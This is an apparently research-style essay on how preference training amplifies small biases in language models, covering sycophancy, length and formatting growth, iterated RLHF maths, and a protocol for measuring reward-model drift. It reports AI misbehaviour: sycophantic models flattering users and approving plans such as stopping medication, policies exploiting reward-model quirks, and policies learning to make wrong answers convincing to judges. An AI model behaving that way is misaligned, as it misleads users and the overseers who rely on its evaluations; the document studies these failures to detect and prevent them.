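Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They used factual questions in which the user either added a wrong guess or challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

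The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. Since the correcting answers had the higher reward on the other 60% to 70%, optimisation should make the policy more accurate on most prompts and more sycophantic on a large minority.

The researchers tested this by applying best-of-N selection to a different language model. As N rose, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less often on prompts where it favored correction. In a looser comparison across all the prompts, the same model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

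The separate instructions may have produced answers that also differed in length or warmth, which the researchers did not control for, so part of the measured lean may reflect style. The best-of-N result is harder to attribute to style, because the same scores predicted movement in both directions. That result is evidence of tilt but has no bearing on reversal, because an answer either endorses the user's mistake or doesn't, which leaves no intermediate levels to form a chain. Nobody asked raters whether they would reject the selected answers, either.

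### Length

Length is the best-known example of a trait growing out of proportion. Park and colleagues examined two public datasets of human preferences. In one, which contains conversations with an assistant, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 in length and the rejected ones 75.7. In the other, which contains summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps of 5% and 8% are small compared with the ordinary variation in length. After DPO on the same data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long on average, many of them longer than almost anything in the data. Lower penalty weights produced longer answers.

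The rule that growth roughly equals the pressure times the gap in the data partly explains this. With a gap of 3.9, length would increase by 39 at a pressure of 10 and by 78 at a pressure of 20, and an increase of 78 would double the length of an average answer. The agreement is only approximate, because the rule assumes weak pressure and pairs drawn from the model being trained. Still, it suggests that answers can double in length without a cycle or a strong preference for long answers.

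GPT-4 compared the results with the preferred answers in the data, not with the outputs of the model before training. When Park and colleagues added a penalty for length, the win rate rose slightly on conversations and fell slightly on summaries, and neither change was statistically significant. The extra length had therefore added little to the win rate, even though GPT-4 is known to rate long answers more highly. The result shows that training pushed the model toward longer answers, perhaps further than was useful, but not that the longer answers were worse.

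A reward model can favor longer answers even when the chosen answers in its training data are not longer on average. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports on a reward model trained on data in which the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones. On a separate test set, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with answer length. This correlation may overstate the bias somewhat, since longer answers in the test set may also have been better.

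Reward models no longer all favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often with or without the padding. All five showed a bias. An older model rewarded the padding, but several newer ones penalised it, sometimes enough to favour a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Three of the five belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which its developers had described as resistant to stylistic bias. Training against some current reward models could therefore make answers too short.

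Fein and colleagues found that the same five models all scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without hedging than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer began with such an admission, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

Training does not always pass a preference like this on to the policy. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against one of the five reward models, and the trained model's expressed confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Confidence rose, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell, only when they added a length penalty. One possible reason, based on the covariance formula, is that training depends on how confidence and reward vary together across everything the policy writes, whereas Fein and colleagues compared pairs that differed only in the hedge. Confident answers may have differed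 in other ways that offset their reward advantage, and a length penalty could have changed that balance.

### Formatting

Bold text and bulleted lists can spread in the same way. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted them in the answers from nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Lists appeared in 39% of the answers people preferred and 32% of those they rejected. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones. These figures alone don't show that people like formatting, since better language models may use more of it.

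To isolate the effect on a reward model, the researchers first took a preference dataset and removed every example containing the relevant format. They then added a small number of answer pairs that differed only in format, and the formatted answer was always marked as preferred. The table shows how often the resulting reward model preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer.

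| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so the 0.14% that raised the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5% was no more than about 100 pairs. They had such a large effect partly because nothing in the rest of the data opposed them. Similarly, endpoint comparisons reverse the ranking in the ladder when they make up 3% of the data. A few consistent comparisons, whether they favor the extreme or oppose it, can determine how the reward varies with a trait that the other comparisons barely constrain.

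Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against several of these reward models. Bold text and lists became more common in the policies' answers. Both increased even when the reward model had no added pairs, in a policy that already used them heavily. Most of these runs used reward models with more than 1% biased pairs, so the sub-1% result is mainly about what the reward model learned. The researchers counted formats but did not ask anyone to compare the heavily formatted answers with the originals, so this is another case of tilt.

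### Whether judges reject heavily optimised answers

The most direct human evidence comes from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020). In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, they optimised summarisation policies more and more strongly against a reward model and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries written by humans. As optimisation increased, people's preference for the policies' summaries rose at first and then fell, while the reward model predicted that it would keep rising.

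This is evidence that people can dislike what a reward model scores highly, but raters compared the trained policy's summaries with the reference summaries, not with those of the policy before training. If preferences are intransitive, two policies' results against a common opponent don't determine which would win head to head. The pattern fits overshoot, or a policy that had found errors in the reward model. The raters' choices aren't particular evidence of a chain in which every step was an improvement.

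*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a gold-standard reward model to measure such a decline precisely for reward models of many sizes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) interprets the gap between the gold scores and the training reward model's scores as the extent to which a policy exploits the training model's quirks. But such an experiment cannot detect a reversal, because a judge that ranks outputs by score has no cyclic preferences. Any decline must come from overshoot or from errors in the training reward model.

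In a more recent experiment, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*) did compare a trained policy with its starting point, using GPT-4o as the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model against an ordinary reward model whose scores correlated strongly with length, and the trained model's average answer length rose from 198 to 261. GPT-4o rated the trained policy's answers better in 50% of comparisons, the original model's better in 16%, and the rest as ties. If training had caused a reversal, the original model's answers would have won more often.

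Training may still have overshot somewhat. Bu and colleagues also trained a policy against a reward model that adjusted the value of length to the question. Its answers had an average length of 228, and GPT-4o preferred them to the other policy's longer answers by 37% to 28%. A judge that liked some extra length, but not that much, would choose this way, although the two policies probably differed in more than length. In preliminary experiments, the researchers did not see runaway length in every model and dataset.

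Other recent work uses accuracy as the standard. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a finding that a policy trained against an AI judge can learn to make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate, and that these answers can also mislead judges from other model families. A judge misled by such an answer would prefer it to the original, so an endpoint comparison could miss this failure unless the person making it knew the right answer.

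None of these experiments from 2025 and 2026 had people compare a heavily optimised policy's answers with those it gave before training. The evidence that optimisation enlarges small preferences is much stronger than the evidence that raters reject the resulting answers.

### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o looks at first like a chain of small improvements with an unwanted result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together may have made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

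One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer, because that person tends to share any mistake in the prompt. This would apply to ChatGPT users who rate replies to their own messages, although OpenAI does not offer this explanation.

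OpenAI's tests before launch included something close to an endpoint comparison. It gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the model. The offline evaluations also looked good, but most of them measured other things, and none of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched it.

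The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

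The links in this chain were changes to a training procedure, not answers that raters compared one step at a time. A thumbs-up isn't a comparison either, since the user judges a single reply. OpenAI's account suggests that users who could choose between the new model and the old one tended to prefer the new one. This fits a small preference that optimisation enlarged and people came to regret better than it fits a reversal, in which users comparing the two models should have preferred the old one. But OpenAI gives no win rates, and a small test that combined preferences with ratings and usage could have missed that users rejected the new model in the kinds of conversation where the flattery was worst.

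## Whether repeated rounds of training compound the drift

Developers usually train a policy more than once. A reward model goes out of date as the policy's answers change, so some researchers, including Stiennon and colleagues, had people label the updated policy's outputs, retrained the reward model on the new labels and trained the policy again. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this procedure iterated RLHF. Raters labeling the new outputs might catch an excess before it grows, but they might also push the policy another step in the same direction without ever seeing its original outputs.

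### How rounds add up

In many pipelines, the newest model generates the answers for the next round of comparisons and also becomes the next reference policy. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that any bias the model learned from noisy preferences then enters the next round's objective, where it may grow.

The penalty in each round measures only the distance from the previous round's policy. If the reward $r$ stays the same, the best policy is the original reference policy multiplied by $\exp(\text{pressure} \times r)$ after one round and by $\exp(2 \times \text{pressure} \times r)$ after two. Five rounds at a pressure of 1 therefore produce the same policy as one round at a pressure of 5. On the ladder, with the reward fitted to neighbouring levels, five such rounds raise the average level from 1.0 to 9.6.

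However, the reward changes if raters label each new policy's answers. After the first of those five rounds, the policy's answers average level 2.5, but 31% of random pairs are more than three levels apart. In those pairs, raters choose the lower level 80% of the time. Level 3 now has the best average win rate (57%), ahead of level 4 (47%) and level 5 (40%), so fresh comparisons would stop the climb almost immediately.

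A policy with less varied replies gets no such correction. Suppose it has reached level 5 and writes replies at levels 4, 5 and 6 equally often. The table gives each level's average win rate against that mix, counting a level's win rate against itself as 50%.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Win rate | 80% | 67% | 53% | 40% | 43% | 50% | 57% | 60% | 47% | 33% | 20% |

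Raters see only outputs with praise levels 4 to 6, where the win rate rises with praise, so they rank level 6 highest. They would choose level 0 over level 5 in 80% of comparisons, but the policy no longer writes level 0 outputs. A reward model that extrapolates the trend will correctly favour level 7, but it will also incorrectly favour levels 8 to 10. The next policy then writes outputs at levels 5 to 7, and the same thing happens again.

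On the ladder, whether repeated rounds correct the drift or extend it depends on how much the policy's answers vary. If the policy spreads its replies evenly over four neighbouring levels, the top level has a higher average win rate than the bottom one. Over five levels the two rates are equal, and over six the bottom level's is higher. A real model's replies to a single story probably vary less in praise than they would need to for a correction, based on the ladder's numbers.

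Keeping the old comparisons would not be enough either. A dataset that pools comparisons among levels 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6 still contains no comparison of level 0 with level 6. Its comparisons form a chain between nearby levels, and a reward model fitted to them would rank level 6 first.

### A mathematical model of the loop

Chen and colleagues, whose analysis of a single round of IPO showed how sampling affects rankings, also worked out what happens when the rounds repeat. Their update rule has two settings besides the optimisation pressure. Self-reference, $\alpha$, is how far the reference policy follows the latest model: at 0 it never changes, and at 1 it is always the latest model. The on-policy share, $\lambda$, is the fraction of sampled answers that come from the latest model, while the rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$, such as an earlier model. The next policy is

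$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\Big(\text{pressure} \times \sum_j \mu_t(j)\,P(i \text{ beats } j)\Big), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0.$$

If the policy settles down, setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$ gives the place where it settles:

$$\pi(i) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\exp\Big(\frac{\text{pressure}}{1-\alpha} \times \sum_j \mu(j)\,P(i \text{ beats } j)\Big).$$

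Repetition therefore multiplies the pressure by $1/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is self-reference. When $\alpha$ is 0.9, the long-run policy looks as if developers had applied ten times the pressure. When $\alpha$ is 1, the drift has no limit, because each round adds to the last.

The on-policy share matters for the ladder because the two answers in a pair come independently from the mix $\mu_t$. If 90% of answers come from the latest model and 10% from the first one, 18% of pairs compare a new answer with an old one. If the latest model is at levels 4 to 6 and the first is at level 0, raters would reject the newer answer in these pairs.

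### When preferences form a cycle

For three answers that beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, each winning with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, an even mixture of the three is a resting point of the update rule. With an even reference policy and fixed source, Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable whenever

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \times (\text{pressure} \times \lambda)^2}{3} > 1.$$

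If the policy starts with slightly too much rock, raters see more rock, so paper wins more often and becomes more common, which then helps scissors. When the mixture is close to even, each round rotates the imbalance in this way and multiplies its size by the square root of the left-hand side.

When the margin $a$ is 0.2, each answer beats the next in the cycle 70% of the time. If pressure times on-policy share is 8 and self-reference is 0.45, the left-hand side is 1.06. The imbalance then grows by about 3% a round and moves through all the answers about every six rounds, so the policy favours each answer in turn and never settles. Lowering self-reference to 0.2 reduces the left-hand side to 0.89, and small imbalances die away. With self-reference of 1, any such cycle is unstable, however weak the preferences or the pressure.

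Another theorem guarantees that the policy will settle from any starting point, for any preferences, if

$$\alpha + \frac{\text{pressure} \times \lambda}{2}\,\big\lVert P - \tfrac12 \big\rVert < 1,$$

where the norm measures how far the win rates depart from 50% overall. The condition is cautious. In the rock-paper-scissors example the norm is about 0.35, so with self-reference of 0.2 the guarantee applies only if pressure times on-policy share is below 4.6. At 8, the policy returns to the even mixture if it starts nearby, but the theorem does not cover other starting points.

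The update rule can make a policy oscillate, but it does not keep the policy at the top of the ladder, as drift towards an extreme would. Level 0's win rate against every possible opponent is at least 20 percentage points higher than that of any level from 7 to 10. With full self-reference and a pressure of 5, the odds of each of those four levels relative to level 0 therefore fall by at least 63% every round. The policy might move to them for a while if level 0 had become very rare, but it would eventually leave and probably circle among levels 0 to 6.

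The equations bring level 0 back because they use its true win rate even when the policy almost never writes it. With real data, that win rate can be estimated only if level 0 appears in the comparisons. If level 0 had shrunk to one reply in a million, 100,000 comparisons (200,000 replies) would most likely not include it. A lasting climb requires both a reversal in raters' preferences and a dataset too small to contain the answers they would go back to. The second condition is much easier to meet than it sounds for real language models, because any dataset is tiny compared with the number of possible answers.

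### When preferences agree

Repeated rounds of training can also produce an extreme policy from preferences with no cycle. Chen and colleagues prove this for preferences that get stronger with distance, which they call strongly transitive.

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and the first model writes each half the time. One round at a pressure of 5 raises A's share to 62%. With further rounds, A's share approaches 99.3% if self-reference is 0.9 and 100% if it is 1. The model then almost never writes B, even though raters still prefer it 40% of the time.

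Better samples can speed this up. For example, two good answers and a poor one might have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and −3. Both good answers beat the poor one almost every time, so if 90% of the samples are the poor answer and the rest are split evenly between the good ones, the best answer's average win rate is only 3 points higher than the second-best's. Once the policy has improved and only 10% of the samples are poor, the gap is 21 points, so the same amount of pressure separates the good answers about six times as strongly.

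Chen and colleagues report that a more varied reference policy does not prevent the concentration, because its influence weakens over successive rounds. They find broadly the same oscillation and collapse with DPO.

This collapse is onto the answer raters like best, so they would prefer the trained policy in an endpoint comparison, but the user loses variety. The result also gives some support to the resistance view, because preferences with a single favourite level can be strongly transitive. If raters like level 4 best and the policy overshoots to level 7, they will prefer level 6 to level 7 in the next round's comparisons, and the policy will come back down.

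Less variety in the policy's answers could still make a reversal easier, though Chen and colleagues do not discuss this. As a policy concentrates, the answers in each pair become more alike, and the data lose the comparisons between very different answers that would expose a reversal. The ladder's policy was protected from a long climb only while its replies were spread over five or more levels.

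### Simulations on HelpSteer

To test the theory on real feedback, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored each answer separately on several qualities. They built a table of win probabilities for each prompt with four answers. For every pair of answers, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a probability. After filtering, they had 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and they ran the update rule for 3,000 rounds on each.

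On the cyclic tables, policies swung more widely on average as self-reference increased or as the product of pressure and on-policy share increased, although results varied a good deal between tables. On the transitive tables, the same changes reduced the variety of the final policy to nearly zero.

The cycles in this experiment arose because the quality used to compare each pair of answers was chosen at random. If every pair for a prompt had used the same quality, each probability would have come from the difference between two answers' scores on that quality, and no table could have contained a cycle. Different considerations may well dominate different comparisons in real life, but nobody compared these answers directly, so the 118 tables are not a count of cycles in people's preferences. The "policy" was also a set of four probabilities, not a language model.

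### Fresh labels from a simulated rater

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained language models for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. In each round, this model labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those labels. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy to score well on the smaller model. The penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point had a weight of only 0.0001, so it constrained the policy very little.

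In the first round, the simulated rater's score collapsed as the policy moved further, falling below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies at that divergence still had positive scores. The small reward model's agreement with the simulated rater improved in each round, though by less after the third, and some overoptimisation remained.

The results depended heavily on what Wolf and colleagues carried over from one round to the next. Reward models trained on all the labels so far did better than those trained only on the latest ones. Restarting the policy each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When they continued training the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of earlier policies gave steady improvement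 on average but did not fix the runs that had gone furthest wrong.

These results favour the resistance view when the problem is overshoot or a mistake in the reward model, since new labels corrected much of both. They don't test reversal, because no experiment with a scoring judge can. Pooling such a judge's labels can only bring the small reward model closer to the truth, whereas pooled labels from raters like those on the ladder could form a chain that leads the wrong way.

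Benchmark results from other experiments also level off. A three-round DPO run in *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) raised a model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.4% to 40.0% in the first round, then to 42.2% in the second and 42.4% in the third. The small gain in the last round could mean that the model had stopped changing, or that it was changing in ways that barely affected the benchmark judge's choices.

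Performance can fall, not just level off, when training continues without new labels. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies for five epochs against a preference model. The length-adjusted win rate held up when a controller spread the learning signal over several aspects of preference, but fell by 8 to 9 points between the second and fifth epochs without it. The contrast with Wolf and colleagues' later rounds suggests that new labels help, but the experiments differ in too many ways to measure how much.

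### Training models on their own outputs

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) asked in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* whether a trait grows when each generation of a model learns from the last. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss". GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength and the text's coherence from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above its starting strength in the fourth cycle or later.

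In most of the experiments, each new model started from the original weights and learned to imitate the previous model's outputs, with no comparisons. When the outputs were free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials amplified the trait. Amplification was also rare when the outputs were chat replies, and it usually did not recur when the researchers repeated several of the chat runs that had shown it. It recurred in 43 of 170 repeats when they kept the first model with the trait, and in 1 of 170 when they retrained that model too.

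These numbers are reassuring about models that learn by imitating other models' text, which is a fixed target that they usually copy imperfectly. The numbers are only indirect evidence about chains of preferences, because comparisons give a model a direction to move in rather than a target to copy.

The DPO experiments are closer. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues labelled the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, then continued training the latest model. The model at the start of each cycle also served as the reference policy, which corresponds to self-reference of 1 in the equations above. Superstitious optimism grew over a wide range of settings, in some runs nearly to its maximum. Bliss grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and the tendency to give harmful advice barely grew. They did not test sycophancy, the trait most like praise on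 the ladder, with DPO.

When they reset the weights to the original model at the start of every cycle, the growth mostly disappeared. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarts are safer. It also fits the algebra, because with a fixed reference each round starts from the same odds instead of multiplying the last round's.

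In one variation, Roe and colleagues used answers from two cycles earlier as the rejected ones, instead of the original model's answers, so that each comparison was between closely related models. Superstitious optimism still grew reliably, although early models scored almost the same on it as the original. Small differences between generations can therefore add up to a large one, as both the built-in and amplification views require.

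But no raters took part, so nobody could reject an answer. The researchers always marked the newer model's answer as preferred, whatever it contained. They acknowledge that users might stop preferring a model once a trait became extreme. The experiment shows what DPO does when the newer answer is repeatedly marked as preferred, but not whether people would keep preferring it.

### Loss of coherence as a brake

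Raters might stop casting those votes because the text gets worse. In the chat imitation runs of Roe and colleagues, one model reached almost the maximum score for superstitious optimism by writing almost nothing but lucky emojis. Some models with amplified hopelessness repeated apologies or single words. A rater comparing such output with the previous generation's would probably notice the decline without needing to compare the first and last generations.

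Not every trait has this safeguard. Sycophantic chat models began repeating stock phrases of praise but stayed fluent while approving plans such as stopping medication. With continual DPO, too, coherence scores usually stayed high as the trait grew, and only the most aggressive settings caused a severe drop. The subtler damage was that sentences became very short and repetitive. A rater may well accept each slightly shorter version, as the car buyer accepted each small rise in price.

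The successful DPO runs also did not lose variety as they became more extreme. Roe and colleagues measured how many continuations were plausible at each point in a text. For superstitious optimism, this number rose with the trait and fell only in the runs that lost coherence. The models shifted as a whole towards a higher level of the trait, rather than collapsing onto one favourite answer as in the equations of Chen and colleagues, so checks for repeated or near-identical outputs would not have caught the shift.

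### Length growth

Repeated training also makes answers longer. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of the models' own answers, which a small reward model had picked as the best and worst of several candidates. After a single round on 60,000 pairs, answers averaged 2,198 characters, compared with 1,623 when the same reward model ranked answers written by other models. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 16.4% to 25.2%, but only from 20.8% to 23.7% after adjustment for length, so about two-thirds of the apparent improvement was associated with longer answers.

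More rounds improved performance but made the answers grow even longer. The experiment also provides rare evidence on how similar the answers in a pair become. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the chosen and rejected answers had an average similarity of 0.86 when the model wrote both, and 0.64 when other models wrote them. At least in this dataset, comparing a model's own outputs means comparing answers that are close in meaning.

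Shen and colleagues suspect that similarity between the paired answers causes part of the length problem. The reward model is unreliable at ranking two nearly identical answers, and DPO then pushes their probabilities apart regardless. They reduced the problem by changing the training objective, and it was generally milder in models that were more capable to begin with. These findings suggest that runaway length depends partly on the training method and is not an inevitable result of pairwise data.

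A reward model did all the ranking, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have kept choosing the longer answer. A fixed reward model with a slight bias toward length applies that bias in every round. If the reference policy moves between rounds, the resulting tilt compounds even though the bias stays the same.

### Fresh labels from people

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of many rounds of training with new human labels. It describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's user-created chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed to make conversations more engaging. For each version, trained annotators compared new replies, and the developers retrained their reward models and then the chat model. The developers compare the process to climbing a hill by sampling the ground around the current position, which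 is also a fair description of a chain of small pairwise preferences.

A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices in live chats 61% of the time for the latest batch in its training data, but only 50% to 51% of the time for the next three batches, which was good reason to collect new labels. A later reward model, trained on all four batches, was right 63% to 67% of the time on each of them.

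Before the public launch, annotators slightly preferred each new version to the previous one, choosing it in 50.2% to 52.5% of side-by-side comparisons. If preferences fit a single score, the four steps from version 3 to version 7 should add up to a gain of between 0.03 and 0.40 in log-odds. Over the same period, the model's win rate against GPT-4o in human comparisons rose from 37.4% to 46.2%, a gain of 0.36 in log-odds. That is near the top of the predicted range, so there is no sign here that the small steps overstated the progress. However, Nie and colleagues report no direct test of version 7 against version 3, and comparing both with GPT-4o is an imperfect substitute.

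Version 12, which came after the launch, went wrong. The reward model trained on user conversations ranked it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but the one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, and replies with emojis had become much more common. The developers changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji use came down over the next three versions.

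The recovery supports the resistance view, but raters' votes were only part of the cause. The team tracked a dozen features of the replies, including emojis, length and tone, and ran a live test of each new release. It had already filtered out comparisons whose answers differed too much in length or emojis. The team also trained each version afresh from Meta's Llama 3.1 model, and restarting this way removed most of the growth in Roe and colleagues' experiments. Average reply length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens (word fragments) throughout.

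Some traits still changed a lot. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, which users may simply have liked. Even after the correction, the share containing emojis was more than three times as high in version 15 as in version 1. Each version had to do well against the one before it, but Nie and colleagues do not report asking anyone to compare the last version with the first.

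## How to measure the drift

A developer can test a reward model for drift before training any policy against it. The test needs a ladder of real replies, a few hundred human comparisons and the reward model's scores for the same replies.

### Building a ladder

The replies should differ in only one trait, which is hard to arrange. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add a single trait, such as flattery or jargon. In one sample pair, a nine-word answer on the benefits of exercise becomes a 24-word answer that mostly praises the question and no longer mentions research. A rater who preferred the plain version might be objecting to the flattery, the extra length or the missing research.

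A language model that rewrites an answer to add praise may also tidy the grammar. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each altered answer a second time to remove the trait, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. The developer can take a similar precaution with eleven levels by having the same language model write every level from one neutral reply, keeping the criticisms, the facts and the length fixed. To keep the length equal, level 0 will need some neutral sentences where level 10 has praise.

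Another method controls the trait from inside the network. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues trained a vector that made Llama-3.1-70B seek a relationship with the user, for example by expressing emotion or talking about itself. Adding or subtracting multiples of this vector as the model generated text produced five levels of the trait. In a calibration study, 297 people confirmed that the behaviour grew in even steps and that the text stayed coherent. Steering gives fine control over the trait's strength, but it can also change the content of a reply.

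Any ladder needs this kind of calibration study, because comparing levels 5 and 6 wastes money if people can't tell them apart. The steps should also be about as large as the differences raters see in ordinary data collection, where they compare two answers the policy writes to the same prompt.

### Choosing the pairs

Scoring the eleven replies with the reward model takes very little compute, so it should come first. The scores give the model's predictions for all 55 pairs and identify the level that training will favour. If the reward peaks at level 7, the important endpoint comparison is level 7 against level 0.

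Raters then compare neighbouring levels, levels about five apart, and the endpoints. The same people should judge all three kinds of pair. Chawla and colleagues argue that a mixture of consistent rankings can look like one inconsistent judge, and the same confusion could arise if one group of raters judged the neighbours and another judged the endpoints. Having each rater judge every kind of pair also shows whether individuals reverse their preferences or the reversal appears only in the pooled votes.

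Each comparison a rater makes should use a different story, so that nobody recognises an earlier reply, and half the raters should see the higher level first. The screen should show only two replies. When Tripathi and colleagues showed model judges three answers and then replaced one with a different answer, the judges reversed their ranking of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

Raters should be able to declare a tie instead of guessing. When calculating the drift gap, a tie can count as half a win for each reply. But if the reward model was trained on forced choices, it predicts forced choices, so raters who declare a tie should also say which reply they lean toward.

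### Calculating the drift gap

If the top level wins a share $w$ of the endpoint comparisons, then

$$\text{drift gap} = \big[\,r(\text{top}) - r(\text{bottom})\,\big] - \ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

For a reward model fitted to the ladder's neighbouring levels, this is the gap of 5.44 found earlier. If the top level won four of 20 endpoint comparisons, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 4.3 to 6.5, far from zero even with such a small sample. If the top level lost all 20, the logarithm would be infinite, and the usual remedy is to add half a win to each side.

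Raters may accept the endpoint even when the drift gap is large. If they preferred the warmer reply 60% of the time at every distance, the gap would still be 3.65, although they would accept level 10. The gap measures how far the reward model overstates the raters' preference, but only the win rate shows whether they prefer the opposite, so both belong in the results.

Using rescaled scores or averaging score differences across stories can distort the gap. Score differences are log-odds only on the scale that Bradley-Terry training produces, and developers often rescale rewards before reinforcement learning, so the test should use the original scores. With many stories, the developer should convert each score difference to a predicted win rate before averaging. Suppose level 10 scores 6 points above level 0 on half the stories and the same as level 0 on the rest. The average difference of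 3 corresponds to a 95% win rate, but the predicted win rates average 75%.

### Telling the kinds of drift apart

Overshoot can also produce a large drift gap. In the earlier example, where raters liked level 4 best, the log-odds of preferring level 10 to level 0 are 2.0 under a straight-line reward and −1.0 among raters, a gap of 3.0. To identify the cause, the developer has to look at the steps near the top.

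| Steps near the top | Top level against level 0 | Independent check of the top level | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher level wins | Raters reject the top | Not needed | Reversal |
| Higher level loses | Raters usually reject the top | Not needed | Overshoot |
| Higher level wins | Raters accept the top | Fails | Tilt |
| Higher level wins | Raters accept the top | Passes | No harmful drift found |

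In a case of overshoot, raters can still accept the top level if it is only a little past their favourite. Overshoot and reversal can also occur together. Raters might prefer every step up to level 7, dislike the steps above it, and still choose level 0 over level 7. Comparing level 0 with the last level that raters prefer to the one below it would reveal this.

Pairs five levels apart provide a second test for telling reversal from overshoot. On the ladder, the higher level wins 20% of these comparisons, whatever the starting level. In the overshoot example, level 5 wins 68% of comparisons with level 0, but level 10 wins only 15% of comparisons with level 5. Rejection points to reversal if it depends on the distance between two replies, and to overshoot if it depends on how high their levels are.

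The independent check should not rely on the raters' side-by-side preferences. For agreement with false beliefs, the check can be an answer key. For praise, a writing teacher could read each reply on its own and judge whether it would help the author revise the story. Experts can disagree about whether a reply would help, so a diagnosis of tilt will often be less certain than the other two.

### How many comparisons

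The table gives the number of independent comparisons needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing a win rate from 50%, with a 5% two-sided error rate.

| True win rate of the higher level | Example | Comparisons |
|---:|---|---:|
| 60% | One step on the ladder | 195 |
| 55% | A weaker step | 780 |
| 37% | Level 10 against level 9 in the overshoot example | 110 |
| 20% | Level 10 against level 0 on the ladder | 20 |

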